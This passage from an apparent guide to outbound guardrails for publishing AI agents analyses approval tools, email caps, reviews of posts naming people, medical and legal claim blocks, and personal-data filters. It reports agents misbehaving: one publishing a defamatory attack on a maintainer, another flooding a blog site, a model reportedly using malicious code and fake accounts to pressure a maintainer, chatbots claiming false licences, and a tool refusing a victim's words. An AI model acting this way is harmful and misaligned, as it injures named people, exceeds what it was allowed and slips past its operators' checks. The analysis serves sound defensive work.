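On April 14, about four months after Willison's post, Sage adopted most of what he wanted by introducing a tool for requesting approval. A bug lost the first day's requests, and approvals were slow afterwards, according to AI Digest's *#rest Collaboration Showcase*. As Binksmith describes the current system, an agent must name the recipient and supply the content before it contacts a person or posts on a website meant for people. Sage approves the request only if the message would give the recipient "substantial value", because agents often overestimated that value or ignored it.

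The logs contain some evidence that this worked. In June 2026, Sage gave the agents a goal much like the poverty one, to reduce global suffering. This time they built a website of first-aid guides, and AI Digest's *Reduce global suffering as much as you can!* (2026) mentions no email campaign. The agents estimated that they had reached almost nobody, but the October emails had achieved nothing either. The comparison is rough, since the models had changed and the log is another AI-written summary. Sage has released the full transcripts to researchers, who could count the emails before and after each change.

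The approval rule exempts contact with AIs outside the Village. *More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026) reports that during the spring fundraiser, a Claude Opus agent joined ClawPrint, a small blogging site for agents, and wrote 187,270 of the site's 187,460 comments. Somebody still has to run the site, even if its users are agents. A rate limit would have prevented this flood of comments, but the approval rule didn't because it only covers contact with people.

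### Four limits on contact with strangers

Opus and another agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent 78 emails between them in the first two days of the kindness campaign. A cap of ten emails a day for each agent would have stopped 38 of them. It would not have stopped the emails to van Rossum and Pike, which were Opus's second and third on Christmas Day.

A cap on new recipients counts only people the agent has not written to before. An agent organising an event could then exchange 30 emails with a venue while approaching, for example, only two strangers a day. Almost every email in the kindness campaign was a first contact, so this cap would have worked like a very low daily cap on all emails. But in the poverty campaign, the agents sent charities follow-ups with "TODAY ONLY" deadlines, which the cap would not count. The operator should also block a second message until the recipient answers the first.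 All the agents need to share one list of recipients, or several may approach the same charity, as happened with Heifer.

With an opt-in list, the agent can write only to people who have asked to hear from it. Software can enforce this exactly, and it would have blocked the emails to Pike, van Rossum and Abramov, but also the one to the chair-caning business, whose owner was pleased. After the complaints, the agents built a prototype web form where people could request help and tick a box to consent. Such a form needs to confirm that the address belongs to the person who typed it, because otherwise people could sign up others without their consent.

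An opt-in audience can be enough for some projects. When the agents held another San Francisco event in June 2026, they had a human organiser, a public sign-up page and a mention in Sage's newsletter. More than 70 people signed up and 15 came, according to AI Digest's *Village Echoes* (2026).

The remaining option is for a person to review the first message to each new recipient. The 157 acts of kindness averaged about 39 a day, so one person spending two minutes on each could have reviewed a day's messages in about 80 minutes. The charity emails would have taken longer, because the reviewer would have had to look up what Heifer actually wrote.

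But a reviewer at Sage might well have approved the email to Pike. It was kind and accurate, it fitted the goal Sage had set, and Sage did not expect people to mind. A reviewer looking for errors would have found nothing wrong. Sage now asks whether a message is worth the recipient's time, and a reviewer who asked that would probably have stopped the email.

| Control | Pike's email | Main weakness |
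|---|---|---|
| Ten emails a day per agent | Sent | Strangers still receive most of what gets through |
| Two new recipients a day per agent | Blocked that day | Does not count repeated messages to one person |
| Opt-in list | Blocked | Also blocks messages that strangers would welcome |
| Review of first contacts | Depends on what the reviewer asks | Takes a person's time |

An opt-in list is the best default for an agent that has no reason to write to strangers. If its task requires new contacts, the operator can add a review of the first message to each one and cap the number of messages so the reviewer can keep up.

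Sage's approval tool still depends on agents following an instruction, since an agent that forgets to ask can open Gmail and press "send". The operator could enforce approval by having the mail server deliver only to approved addresses, but it would also have to block other webmail sites and direct connections to outside mail servers.

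## An agent's blog attack on a software maintainer

The AI Village's email to Rob Pike was polite and went only to him. In February 2026, another agent published a blog post attacking Scott Shambaugh by name. He is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts that has about 130 million downloads a month. The attack is a hard test for outbound guardrails because a single post did the damage, gave no medical or legal advice, and didn't need an email address or phone number.

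### A rejected code change

By early 2026, coding agents were sending open-source projects more poor-quality code than volunteers could comfortably review. Matplotlib responded by requiring any new code to have a person behind it who can show they understand the change. Shambaugh explained this in his first post about the affair, which appears in the AI Incident Database as *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). He then published three more posts under the same title on his blog, The Shamblog.

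The agent ran on OpenClaw under the name MJ Rathbun. It sent matplotlib a pull request that replaced a slow way of combining arrays in three files. The agent measured a 36% drop in the operation's running time, from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds. Shambaugh closed the request because the project had reserved the task for human newcomers. In his second post, he explained that he had found the improvement himself and had spent longer writing it up as a beginner's exercise than he would have spent making the change. The maintainers later decided that the gain was too fragile and varied too much between machines, so they wouldn't have accepted the code from anyone.

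The agent next looked up Shambaugh's GitHub profile and past contributions, using commands it listed in a blog post dated the same day, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026). It found at least seven performance improvements of his that the project had accepted, including a 25% speedup, and treated them as proof of hypocrisy. It then wrote "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story", published it on its own website and linked to it in a comment on the closed request. The comment ended, "Judge the code, not the coder. Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib," as quoted by Willison (2026).

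In the roughly 1,100-word post, the agent claimed that Shambaugh felt threatened by AI and had closed the request out of insecurity, to protect "his little fiefdom". It presented invented details as fact and used personal information from elsewhere on the web to argue that he was "better than this". The agent later apologised in the GitHub thread and in a new post, but left the attack online.

Shambaugh at first called the attack "ineffectual". In his second post he called it effective because, by his rough estimate, a quarter of the comments he had seen took the agent's side, mostly where somebody had linked directly to its blog. People who read only the attack had no easy way to tell which parts were false. He also worried that a future employer might ask a chatbot about him and get the agent's version.

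He was better prepared than most people would be. As he wrote in his third post on The Shamblog, he already knew that the author was an AI agent, so he didn't have to wonder whether an obsessive stranger might come after him. He also had hours free that day to draft a reply.

### An operator who did not want to be asked

The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the agent a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. The agent was supposed to find and fix bugs in scientific software. It ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which protected the operator's personal data but not the people the agent wrote about.

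Shambaugh published the operator's statement in his fourth post on The Shamblog. In it, the operator described "five to ten word replies with min supervision". When the agent reported a comment on its work, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it was published. After the agent reported complaints about the attack, the operator replied "you should act more professional" and kept the agent running for another six days.

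The operator had also told the agent to blog often about its work instead of sending messages, so the public blog was the operator's main way of monitoring it. A private log would have worked just as well, and the operator could have read the attack there before anyone else did.

The agent's personality file, SOUL.md, began by describing the agent as a "scientific programming God!" It also contained the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech". The text under the heading "The Only Real Rule" was "Don't be an asshole. Don't leak private shit. Everything else is fair game." Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was. It had none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training, and no instructions to harm anyone.

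### Who decided what

Shambaugh thinks there is a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. His best evidence that the agent acted on its own is the timing. The account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and the attack appeared eight hours in. The research and two long posts also came too quickly for someone working by hand.

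This is good evidence that software did the work, but much weaker evidence about who had the idea. An operator could type "write a post about him" in a few seconds. Willison thought an OpenClaw agent might well write such a post on its own, but noted that an operator could also easily prompt one to do it. Shambaugh had no logs beyond the agent's activity on GitHub. The operator's denial is also unclear because it includes the words "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", although the surrounding sentences suggest that a "not" is missing.

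It is also unclear who wrote the personality file. The agent could edit it, and the operator didn't know when "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" were added. Spelling mistakes such as "Your a scientific programming God!" suggest a human wrote some lines, while others read like a model's work. An operator who saves dated copies of the file where the agent can't change them can answer this question quickly.

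An approval step might not have stopped the attack, because the operator may have wanted it and would then have approved it. Shambaugh's estimates imply a one-in-four chance that a person was behind the attack. In that case, only GitHub could have intervened. It hosted both the website and the comment, and required no review before either was published.

### Invented quotations in the news coverage

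On February 13, the technology site Ars Technica published an article about the attack that included invented quotations from Shambaugh. In one, he warned that agents can "research individuals, generate personalized narratives, and publish them online at scale". Shambaugh spotted the quotations and asked for a correction.

Ars Technica retracted the article two days later. Its *Editor's Note* (2026) blamed an AI tool for the quotations and said the site's written policy already prohibited AI-generated material unless it was clearly labelled and included for demonstration.

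TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* includes an account from Benj Edwards, the reporter responsible. He said he had finished the article in bed with a fever. He had asked an AI tool to extract exact quotations from Shambaugh's blog, but it refused because the post described harassment. When he pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why, he got a paraphrase, which he used as a quotation without checking the original. Edwards said his co-author played no part in the error. Nobody at the site caught it before publication.

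Ars Technica's reader-facing *AI policy* (2026), last updated in April, makes anyone who uses an AI tool responsible for the accuracy of the result, and they can't pass that responsibility to an editor. The rule doesn't prevent a feverish reporter from forgetting to check. Software could check quotations almost perfectly by searching the source for each passage in quotation marks and holding the article if the words weren't there, with some allowance for punctuation and marked omissions. An operator can add the same check to the gate of any agent that quotes people.

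Shambaugh saw the retraction as an example of accountability working. Readers knew which publication had made the mistake, the reporter apologised under his own name, and the false article was gone within two days. By contrast, the agent's operator was anonymous, and its blog post attacking him stayed online.

### How each control would have handled the post

A rate limit can't prevent an attack made in a single post. A cap of one post a day would only have delayed the agent's second post about the affair, and possibly its apology.

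Reviewing the agent's first posts would have helped only if the attack had been among them. The agent already had posts on its website, and a reviewer might have been checking less carefully by then. As with TomWikiAssist, a reviewer would have learned little about how the agent behaves in a dispute from routine posts with no problems. An operator could learn more during the review period by rejecting some of the agent's work in a private test project and reading what it drafts in response.

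A standing approval requirement would have shown the operator the attack before publication, and even a tired reviewer should have noticed a stranger's full name in the title. But this operator, who had told the agent not to ask and reacted mildly when the complaints came in, might have approved it anyway. A different reviewer, such as a colleague with no stake in the experiment, would have been more likely to refuse.

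A category block on medical and legal advice would not have stopped the post. A block on harassment might have, if its classifier had recognised the long speculation about a named man's insecurity. But such a block can also reject a victim's description of harassment, as Edwards says the tool did when it refused to extract Shambaugh's words. The same mistake in a check before publication could hold back a victim's reply.

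A personal-data filter that checks for contact details would have let the attack through if the post contained none. A person's name is also personal data, but masking it would have achieved little. The agent linked to the post from the page where Shambaugh had closed its request, so anyone who followed the link would have known who the post was about.

The agent published the post by "pushing" (uploading) a file to the GitHub project behind its website, and it posted the comment with a separate command. A gate on a dedicated posting tool would have missed both, as on Moltbook. One solution is to let the agent upload only to a draft copy of the site and have a person move finished posts to the public copy. The agent's account must not be able to change that arrangement, and its comments need a separate gate.

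### Holding posts that name a person

A more targeted control would hold any post about a named private person until someone approves it. Shambaugh's name was in the attack's title and web address, so a simple name detector would have caught it. The detector should also recognise usernames, because people on GitHub often go by them.

Deciding who is private is harder. Shambaugh has a visible role in a very widely used project, but he is not a politician or a celebrity. A classifier could reasonably label him public, which would let the attack through. It is safer to hold posts about any living person who is not on a short list approved by the operator. An agent that summarises parliamentary debates, for example, could post about members' votes without waiting. The exemption should cover only the kind of post the operator had in mind, since a false accusation against a politician can be defamatory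 too.

Some examples show how the rule would work in practice.

| Draft post | What the rule does | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A claim that a named maintainer rejected code out of insecurity | Holds it | None |
| An argument that matplotlib should accept code from AI agents | Lets it through | None |
| A correction of an error in a named researcher's paper | Holds it | A delay of a few hours, usually harmless |
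| A comment thanking a contributor by username | Holds it | Wastes the reviewer's time |
| A warning that a thief controls a named maintainer's account | Holds it | Users may install harmful code in the meantime |
| An insult aimed at "whoever closed request 31132" | Probably lets it through | Readers can easily look up the name |

The agent had reason to question whether a project should judge code by who wrote it. Under this rule, it could have published that argument immediately, as long as it left Shambaugh out. The rule would mostly delay criticism of individuals, some of which is valuable, such as pointing out that a researcher has miscalculated a result or that a seller has cheated customers. Waiting a few hours rarely makes such a post less useful. The greater danger is that a busy or timid reviewer never approves it. Agents need a quick way to get urgent warnings to a person, and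 they can often send them privately to the project first.

The rule would also hold many harmless comments for review on a site like GitHub, where people address each other by username. If an agent writes 20 posts and comments a day, half of them name someone, and each of those takes five minutes to review, the reviewer would need 50 minutes a day. Exempting replies to people already in the conversation would save much of that time, but it would have let through the comment "Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib." The rule would still have held the blog post, so the link in the comment would not have worked.

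The reviewer of a held post should first look for claims about what a person thinks or feels, because an agent rarely has evidence for them. Without its guesses about Shambaugh's motives, the attack would have been little more than a complaint about a policy. The reviewer should then check the factual claims, including any that the agent found by searching for the person's name. Finally, the reviewer should consider whether they would publish the post under their own name. An anonymous operator can avoid that question, so platforms have good reason to ask for a responsible contact before an agent can write about individuals.

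### What OpenClaw's default files ask of an agent

An operator could write the same rule into the agent's files instead of building a gate. OpenClaw's default SOUL.md, which Wilson and colleagues reprint, already contains similar instructions to "be careful with external actions (emails, tweets, anything public)" and "When in doubt, ask before acting externally." Neither line appears in the version Rathbun's operator shared. The reprinted default comes from an April release, so the file Rathbun started with may have been different.

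Restoring those lines might not have prevented the attack. "When in doubt" applies only if the model treats the situation as doubtful, and the attack contained the sentence "I know where I stand." The "Ask first" rule in the default AGENTS.md was also ambiguous about this kind of publishing, because the same file let agents "commit and push" their own changes without asking. Rathbun published its post with those commands. The operator had also repeatedly told the agent not to ask.

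Rathbun's file included one relevant prohibition, "Don't be an asshole", but the agent published the attack. The file also encouraged it to push back and never stand down. The agent would have had to weigh a rule about named people against those lines too.

### Agents told to check themselves

Wilson and colleagues gave stricter instructions to two of their thirteen Moltbook agents, Sentinel and Ghost. Before every post, these agents had to ask, "Is this necessary? Is this accurate? Is this safe?" If any answer was "no" or "uncertain", they were not to post. Two others, Maverick and Drifter, were allowed to post freely on their own judgement.

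| Agent | Instructions | Memory between sessions | Disagreement phrases per 100 sentences | Communities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel | Check every post | Yes | 4.8 | 4 |
| Ghost | Check every post | No | 7.0 | 11 |
| Maverick | Post freely | Yes | 6.3 | 8 |
| Drifter | Post freely | No | 5.8 | 5 |

The cautious pair averaged 5.9 disagreement phrases per 100 sentences and the free pair 6.0, so the instruction to check had no visible effect on how often the agents disagreed. Ghost's instructions also discouraged it from joining new communities, yet it took part in eleven, more than any other agent in the study. Wilson and colleagues suggest that Ghost never settled into a habit because it had no memory. With only one agent in each condition, chance could also explain the result.

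None of these figures measures harm. The researchers measured the posts' length, style and community, and counted disagreement by searching for phrases such as "however" and "I disagree". The two sentences quoted above from Rathbun's comment to Shambaugh contain none of the phrases on their list, so they would score zero. The study also doesn't report how many drafts Sentinel and Ghost decided not to post, which would be the most direct sign that the checks had an effect. It therefore can't show whether such instructions prevent harmful posts.

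Another agent in the study, Contrarian, had an instruction that bears directly on the Shambaugh case: "Never personally attack. Critique ideas, not agents." It used far more disagreement phrases than any other agent, about 33 per 100 sentences. Those phrases could be civil, so someone would have to read the posts to know whether Contrarian followed the rule.

A more useful experiment would reproduce the rejection. Researchers could give one group of agents the default files and another group the same files without the cautions, then have a simulated maintainer reject each agent's code. People who don't know which group each agent is in would count the drafts that attack the maintainer. The experiment might need several hundred runs, because attacks could be rare even without the cautions.

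The experiment should record what agents do as well as how they answer questions about harm, since the two can differ. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) reports that during a cybersecurity test in July 2026, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure a software maintainer into accepting it, though no real-world harm resulted. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

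## Blocking medical and legal claims

A block on medical and legal claims protects readers, who may trust a confident post and act on it. The attack on Scott Shambaugh, by contrast, harmed the person it was about. Much of the recent legal action in the United States concerns the narrower problem of a company or its chatbot claiming to do the work of a licensed professional.

### DoNotPay's "robot lawyer"

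DoNotPay advertised its subscription service as "the world's first robot lawyer". The service, which at one point cost $36 every two months, offered help with legal problems from parking tickets to divorce settlements. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (2025), which enforces consumer-protection law, finalised an order requiring the company to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. DoNotPay neither admitted nor denied the charges.

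The Federal Trade Commission's *Decision and Order* lets DoNotPay keep offering legal help, but bars it from advertising that its service works like a human lawyer, or performs any professional service as a professional would, unless it has reliable evidence. The evidence must be tests or studies that qualified people have conducted objectively, using methods their profession accepts. The order lasts 20 years and also covers medical, psychological and veterinary services. In a reply to public comments, the agency explained that it drew the order broadly to keep DoNotPay from repeating the deception.

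The reasoning rests on DoNotPay's lack of testing. According to the Federal Trade Commission's *Complaint*, the company did not have lawyers test its legal features, and its employees had not tested the quality of most of them either. When a person wanted to sue over an assault, the chatbot asked only for a short phrase describing the incident. If the person added more at the end, the chatbot gave a stock reply about account settings. It then produced a half-page letter demanding money. A lawyer would have asked when and where the assault happened, because the deadline for suing depends on both.

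DoNotPay's chief executive also told the State Bar of California in January 2022 that the company would stop calling its service the world's first robot lawyer. In June 2023 the company said it had removed "robot lawyer" from its website and related social media, but its app-store listings still made such claims that November. Checking each new advertisement with software could have been more reliable, since searching for a fixed phrase is easy.

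### California's rule on health-care titles

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (AB 489, 2025) has been in force since January 2026. It bars anyone who develops or deploys an AI system from using a title or phrase that falsely implies a health-care licence, either in advertising or in the way the system works. They also may not imply that a licensed person is giving the advice when it comes from the AI.

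California already prohibited unlicensed people from using such titles. AB 489 lets the licensing boards enforce those rules against AI developers and deployers, and the boards can ask a court for an injunction. The law sets no fine of its own, but each use of a prohibited term is a separate violation. An agent that signed 216 comments a day as "your online nurse" could produce at least 216 violations daily.

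Mia Bonta, the Assembly member who introduced AB 489, argued at a hearing that lawmakers should steer AI to be "helpful versus harmful to the work of our clinicians" (Office of Assemblymember Mia Bonta, 2025). The bill doesn't prohibit AI from discussing health, so an agent can still explain how a medicine works if it doesn't pretend to be a pharmacist.

### A psychiatrist on Character.AI

Character.AI users have created more than 18 million chatbot characters for other people to talk to. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) describes how a state investigator searched the site for "psychiatry" and chose a character called Emilie, whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient."

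The investigator wrote that he felt sad, empty and tired. The chatbot, Emilie, mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. When he asked about its qualifications, it claimed to have practised for seven years and to hold a Pennsylvania licence, and gave an invalid licence number. Users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times by mid-April 2026.

Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies, the company behind the site, on May 1. The state is seeking an injunction, and under its Medical Practice Act it does not have to show that the chatbot injured anyone. Governor Josh Shapiro's administration described the suit as the first enforcement action of its kind announced by a US governor.

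In its defence, the company says that users create the characters for entertainment and that notices in each chat tell people to treat everything as fiction. The law firm Cooley (2026) warns that disclaimers may not be enough, and that a regulator could use them to show that a company knew the law. Claiming to be a licensed doctor can violate Pennsylvania's statute even if no treatment follows.

White (2026), in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI*, reported that chatbots on five more websites, including Replika and Talkie, gave false Pennsylvania licence numbers. The reporter had chosen or created doctor characters and then asked for the numbers. The test shows that the sites did not reliably block such claims, but it did not measure how often ordinary users encounter them.

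A check on new characters could have flagged Emilie's description before the first conversation. Character.AI might reasonably want to keep fictional doctors, for example in a hospital drama. It could allow these characters and still block any claim to a real licence.

Operators of publishing agents have an easier decision, because an AI agent can't hold a medical or law licence and any claim that it does is false. Blocking these claims loses almost no information. The check has to distinguish "I'm a nurse" from "my owner is a nurse", and it should cover the agent's account name and profile as well as its posts. Cooley reports that Delaware now prohibits any "nonhuman entity" from using titles such as "doctor" or "registered nurse".

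Pennsylvania sued the company rather than the user who created Emilie. That might worry other platforms, but a ruling against Character.AI might not apply to a forum like Moltbook. Character.AI also runs the model that writes the replies, while Moltbook mostly displays text that other people's agents have written.

### Advice without a false title

A second group of cases concerns the advice itself. In March 2026 Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sued OpenAI in Illinois for practising law without a licence. Kalish (2026) explains in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* that a woman who had settled a disability claim later wanted to reopen it. Her lawyer told her the settlement ruled this out, and she allegedly turned to ChatGPT.

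Nippon wants $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sues OpenAI for practising law*. OpenAI said the complaint "lacks any merit whatsoever". The case was still pending in October. Kalish points out that Nippon relied on a law from the mid-1800s about unlicensed individuals, although Illinois has a 1917 law about corporations that seems to fit better.

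States differ on how far to restrict AI advice. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Vermont, Illinois and Nevada. Utah has agreed terms that allow ElizaChat, a mental-health chatbot company, to operate with some regulatory flexibility. Colorado has been more permissive on legal advice (Berman, 2026, *Colorado policy could shield AI from complaints regarding unauthorized practice of law*).

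OpenAI's 2025 usage policies prohibit customers from using its models for "tailored advice that requires a license, such as legal or medical advice" unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. The law firm Baker Donelson notes that the models still answer such questions. The clause is a term of use that no technical block enforces, and it shifts responsibility onto users, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*. Those users include operators who build publishing agents on OpenAI's models, and they can't assume that the model will refuse to write a risky post.

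### How a category block works

A category block needs a written definition, a classifier that scores each draft against it, a threshold, and an action for drafts that score above the threshold.

The definition of the blocked category matters most, and one written for a chatbot may not suit public posts. OpenAI's clause covers "tailored" advice, but a post telling all epilepsy patients to stop their medication isn't tailored to anyone. Llama Guard, a family of safety classifiers from Meta, has a broader category called "specialized advice", which covers specialised financial, medical and legal advice, as well as statements that dangerous activities or objects are safe. It would therefore apply to a post that calls a poisonous mushroom edible.

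An operator could use a definition like this one:

*A post gives medical advice if it tells readers to start, stop, change or avoid a treatment, or tells them what their symptoms mean.*

For law, the equivalent would be telling readers whether they have a claim, how long they have to bring it, or what to sign, file or ignore. Both definitions need examples of posts that fall just inside and just outside them. "Drink more water in hot weather" would be a good example of a post to allow.

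The classifier is usually a language model that takes the definition and the draft as input. Llama Guard outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and names the category. The probability it assigns to "unsafe" can serve as a score, and the operator chooses the score at which drafts are blocked.

To choose it sensibly, the operator needs a test set of drafts that a knowledgeable person has already labelled. Precision is the share of flagged drafts that really are advice, and recall is the share of advice that the classifier flags. Suppose the test set has 200 drafts, 40 of which give medical advice. The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

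| Threshold | Advice flagged, out of 40 | Other drafts flagged, out of 160 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 38 | 32 | 54% | 95% |
| 0.6 | 34 | 9 | 79% | 85% |
| 0.9 | 22 | 1 | 96% | 55% |

A low threshold catches nearly all the advice but also blocks many harmless drafts. With a high threshold, nearly every blocked draft contains advice, but almost half of the advice gets through. The precision figures apply only if advice is as common in the agent's real drafts as in the test set, a problem discussed in the next section.

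The operator can also use two thresholds. In this example, the gate could block the 23 drafts that score 0.9 or more, hold the 47 between 0.3 and 0.9 for human review, and publish the remaining 130. Two of the published drafts would contain advice. Reviewing the held drafts at five minutes each would take nearly four hours, and the reviewer would need to know some medicine.

Tests of classifiers on other tasks suggest that some bad posts will get through. Recall was 89% for Anthropic's auto mode and between about 83% and 92% for the guard models in the AgentPolicyForge study. Every command in Anthropic's test was dangerous, so the test can't measure precision. Both tests concerned agents' actions, and a classifier could do better or worse on health posts, so an operator should test it on drafts from its own agent. Even a classifier that caught all 40 advice posts in the example could miss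 about 7% of advice in general, by the same calculation as for Wikipedia's bot trials.

Adding a notice is the weakest action. "This is not medical advice" does little for a reader if the next sentence tells them to stop taking a drug, and anyone quoting that sentence can omit the notice. Cooley adds that a disclaimer doesn't change whether software counts as a medical device under federal law. A notice is more useful on a general explanation, where it can include questions to ask a pharmacist.

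### Three drafts about medicine

Suppose an agent writes three posts for a public forum.

1. "Ibuprofen eases pain by blocking enzymes that the body uses to make prostaglandins."
2. "If your epilepsy tablets make you foggy, stop taking them for a week and see how you feel."
3. "My owner found out in March that he has bipolar disorder, so I keep his mornings free."

The first is a textbook fact. The second is dangerous because suddenly stopping an anti-seizure drug can cause seizures. The third gives no advice but reveals a person's diagnosis. An operator could apply a different rule to each.

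| Draft | Block on medical topics | Block on medical advice | Rule against revealing health information |
|---|---|---|---|
| How ibuprofen works | Blocked | Published | Published |
| Stop your epilepsy tablets | Blocked | Blocked | Published |
| The owner's diagnosis | Blocked | Published | Blocked |

The topic block stops both harmful drafts, but only because it stops everything about medicine. The advice block and the privacy rule together handle all three drafts correctly. An operator who installs only the advice block might think health posts are covered and then publish the diagnosis.

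Blocking the whole topic still makes sense for some agents. An agent that reports software bugs has no reason to mention medicine, so its operator loses little by blocking it. Recognising a topic is also easier than deciding whether a sentence is advice.

Small changes in wording make advice harder to block. "Plenty of people feel sharper after coming off their epilepsy tablets" contains no instruction, but a reader could easily take it as one. A classifier that detects only commands would let it through. The definition of advice should include implied recommendations, and drafts like this one should fall in the range sent for human review.

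The answer for the third draft depends on facts outside the text. The post names nobody, but many Moltbook agents have a public link to their owner's X account, so readers could work out whose diagnosis it is. A filter for phone numbers and email addresses would find nothing. But the owner may write openly about living with bipolar disorder and be happy for the agent to mention it. The operator needs a record of what the owner has agreed to, because a classifier can't determine that from the draft.

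The advice block and the privacy rule would both miss "I'm a licensed pharmacist, and ibuprofen eases pain by blocking enzymes." The medical statement is correct and contains no advice, but the claim to be a licensed pharmacist is false. An operator who relies on those two rules also needs the separate check for claims to hold a licence.

### Accurate information that a block would stop

The main objection to these blocks is that they stop accurate and useful information. Suppose another user posts the second draft on a forum, and the agent tries to reply, "Don't stop your tablets suddenly, because that can cause seizures. Talk to your doctor first." A strict block would stop this reply because it is also medical advice, and the dangerous post would stay up.

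Telling readers to press on a bleeding wound is treatment advice, so a strict advice block would have removed much of the AI Village's first-aid website. Classifiers also wrongly flag text that only describes a harm, as apparently happened when the tool refused to extract Shambaugh's words. A health classifier could similarly reject a patient's account of an overdose or a warning about a fake cure.

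Legal information is valuable too, especially to people without a lawyer. Kalish cites two studies that found signs of AI writing in more than 18% of court filings by people representing themselves. Some of these people presumably couldn't afford a lawyer, and a bad answer may be no worse for them than no answer.

A public post reaches readers whose circumstances the agent doesn't know. A person generally has ten years to sue over a written contract in Illinois, but only four in California. A post that says "you have ten years" is therefore correct for a reader in Illinois but could lead one in California to miss the deadline. Even the advice to drink more water is wrong for some people with heart failure, whose doctors have told them to limit fluids.

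Professional licensing also depends on where the patient is. Law360's *3rd Circ. Says History Backs NJ Telehealth License Rule* reports that a federal appeals court upheld New Jersey's requirement that out-of-state doctors get a local licence before consulting patients there by video or phone. The court found the rule did not trigger the strictest free-speech review. The case was about doctors and their own patients, so it offers only weak support for restricting posts addressed to the general public. But an operator can't choose which states its readers live in, and Cooley suggests following the strictest state's standard as one option.

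Several lawsuits allege that AI advice has caused serious harm. In October 2026 the parents of Bowen Wan, a woman with epilepsy, sued OpenAI over her death. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for coming off her anti-seizure drug, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) reports that her daily dose fell from 400 milligrams to zero and that no court has yet tested the claim that this contributed to her death.

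Another family alleges that ChatGPT advised their 19-year-old son to take Xanax for nausea caused by kratom, a herbal supplement, before he died of an overdose (ABA Journal's *Parents accuse ChatGPT of assisting in son's drug-induced death*). A Florida pastor says ChatGPT's advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive blood clot in his lungs (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*).

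These are allegations, and they can't be used to estimate how often AI advice harms or helps people. All of them involve private chats, where the chatbot could at least have asked about the person's condition and other medicines. An agent publishing a post can't ask its readers first, and the post may reach far more people. Suppose 10,000 people read the post about epilepsy tablets and 60 of them take an epilepsy drug. If one in 20 of those 60 follows the advice, three people stop taking it, and the operator will probably never find out.

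However, the argument about unknown readers should not rule out all public advice, since health services also print leaflets for strangers. A leaflet is safer because someone with medical knowledge has checked it, written in the exceptions, and put an organisation's name on it. An agent's post usually has none of these protections.

Readers also lose less when a publishing agent is blocked from giving advice than when a chatbot is. Someone with a question about their medication misses only an unsolicited answer from a forum agent, and can still ask a pharmacist, read a leaflet or ask a chatbot in private. Blocking advice while allowing general facts is therefore a good default for most publishing agents.

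Operators can reduce the remaining drawbacks by giving the agent a library of approved passages. A clinician or lawyer would write or check each one, including its exceptions and the places where it applies. The gate would let the agent post a passage only if it is word for word and links to its source, and software can check both conditions exactly. The agent could then answer the dangerous post about epilepsy tablets straight away with a doctor-approved warning. It might still choose the wrong passage for a conversation, so a reviewer should read a sample of its replies. Medical guidance and legal deadlines also change, so each passage needs an expiry date after which the gate stops accepting it.

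## Filtering emails, phone numbers and credentials

Email addresses and access keys usually have a recognisable form, so software can find them more easily than it can judge what a post means, which a category block requires. It is harder to tell a private phone number from a company's switchboard number, or a working key from an example in a tutorial.

### How a filter processes a draft

A typical personal-data filter works in five steps.

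1. It normalises the text by removing invisible characters and replacing unusual spaces and look-alike letters with ordinary ones.
2. It searches the result with a set of patterns, one for each kind of data that has a fixed form.
3. It validates each match, for example with a card number's checksum, and raises the match's score if a word such as "phone" appears nearby.
4. It runs a trained model to find names, street addresses and other data without a fixed form.
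5. It masks the data, blocks the post or holds it for a person, depending on the type of data and the score.

The agent publishes the original text, not the normalised copy, so the filter has to record the original position of each character in the copy. Otherwise a mask could cover the wrong part of a sentence.

Presidio, an open-source toolkit that Microsoft originally developed, handles most of this filtering. Microsoft's *PII entities supported by Presidio* lists how the toolkit detects each type of personally identifiable information (PII). It finds card numbers by pattern and checksum, and US Social Security numbers by pattern and nearby words. The default minimum score for a match is zero in Microsoft's reference, so Presidio reports even its weakest matches unless the operator raises the minimum.

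### One email pattern and three addresses

This pattern finds most ordinary email addresses:

`[A-Za-z0-9._%+-]+@[A-Za-z0-9.-]+\.[A-Za-z]{2,}`

The email pattern matches one or more letters, digits or listed punctuation marks, then an @ sign, then a domain name ending in a dot and at least two letters.

| Text in the draft | Result | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| "Write to maria.lopez@example.com" | Match | Mask the address |
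| "Write to maria dot lopez at example dot com" | No match | Mask the address |
| "Journalists can contact press@example.org" | Match | Publish |

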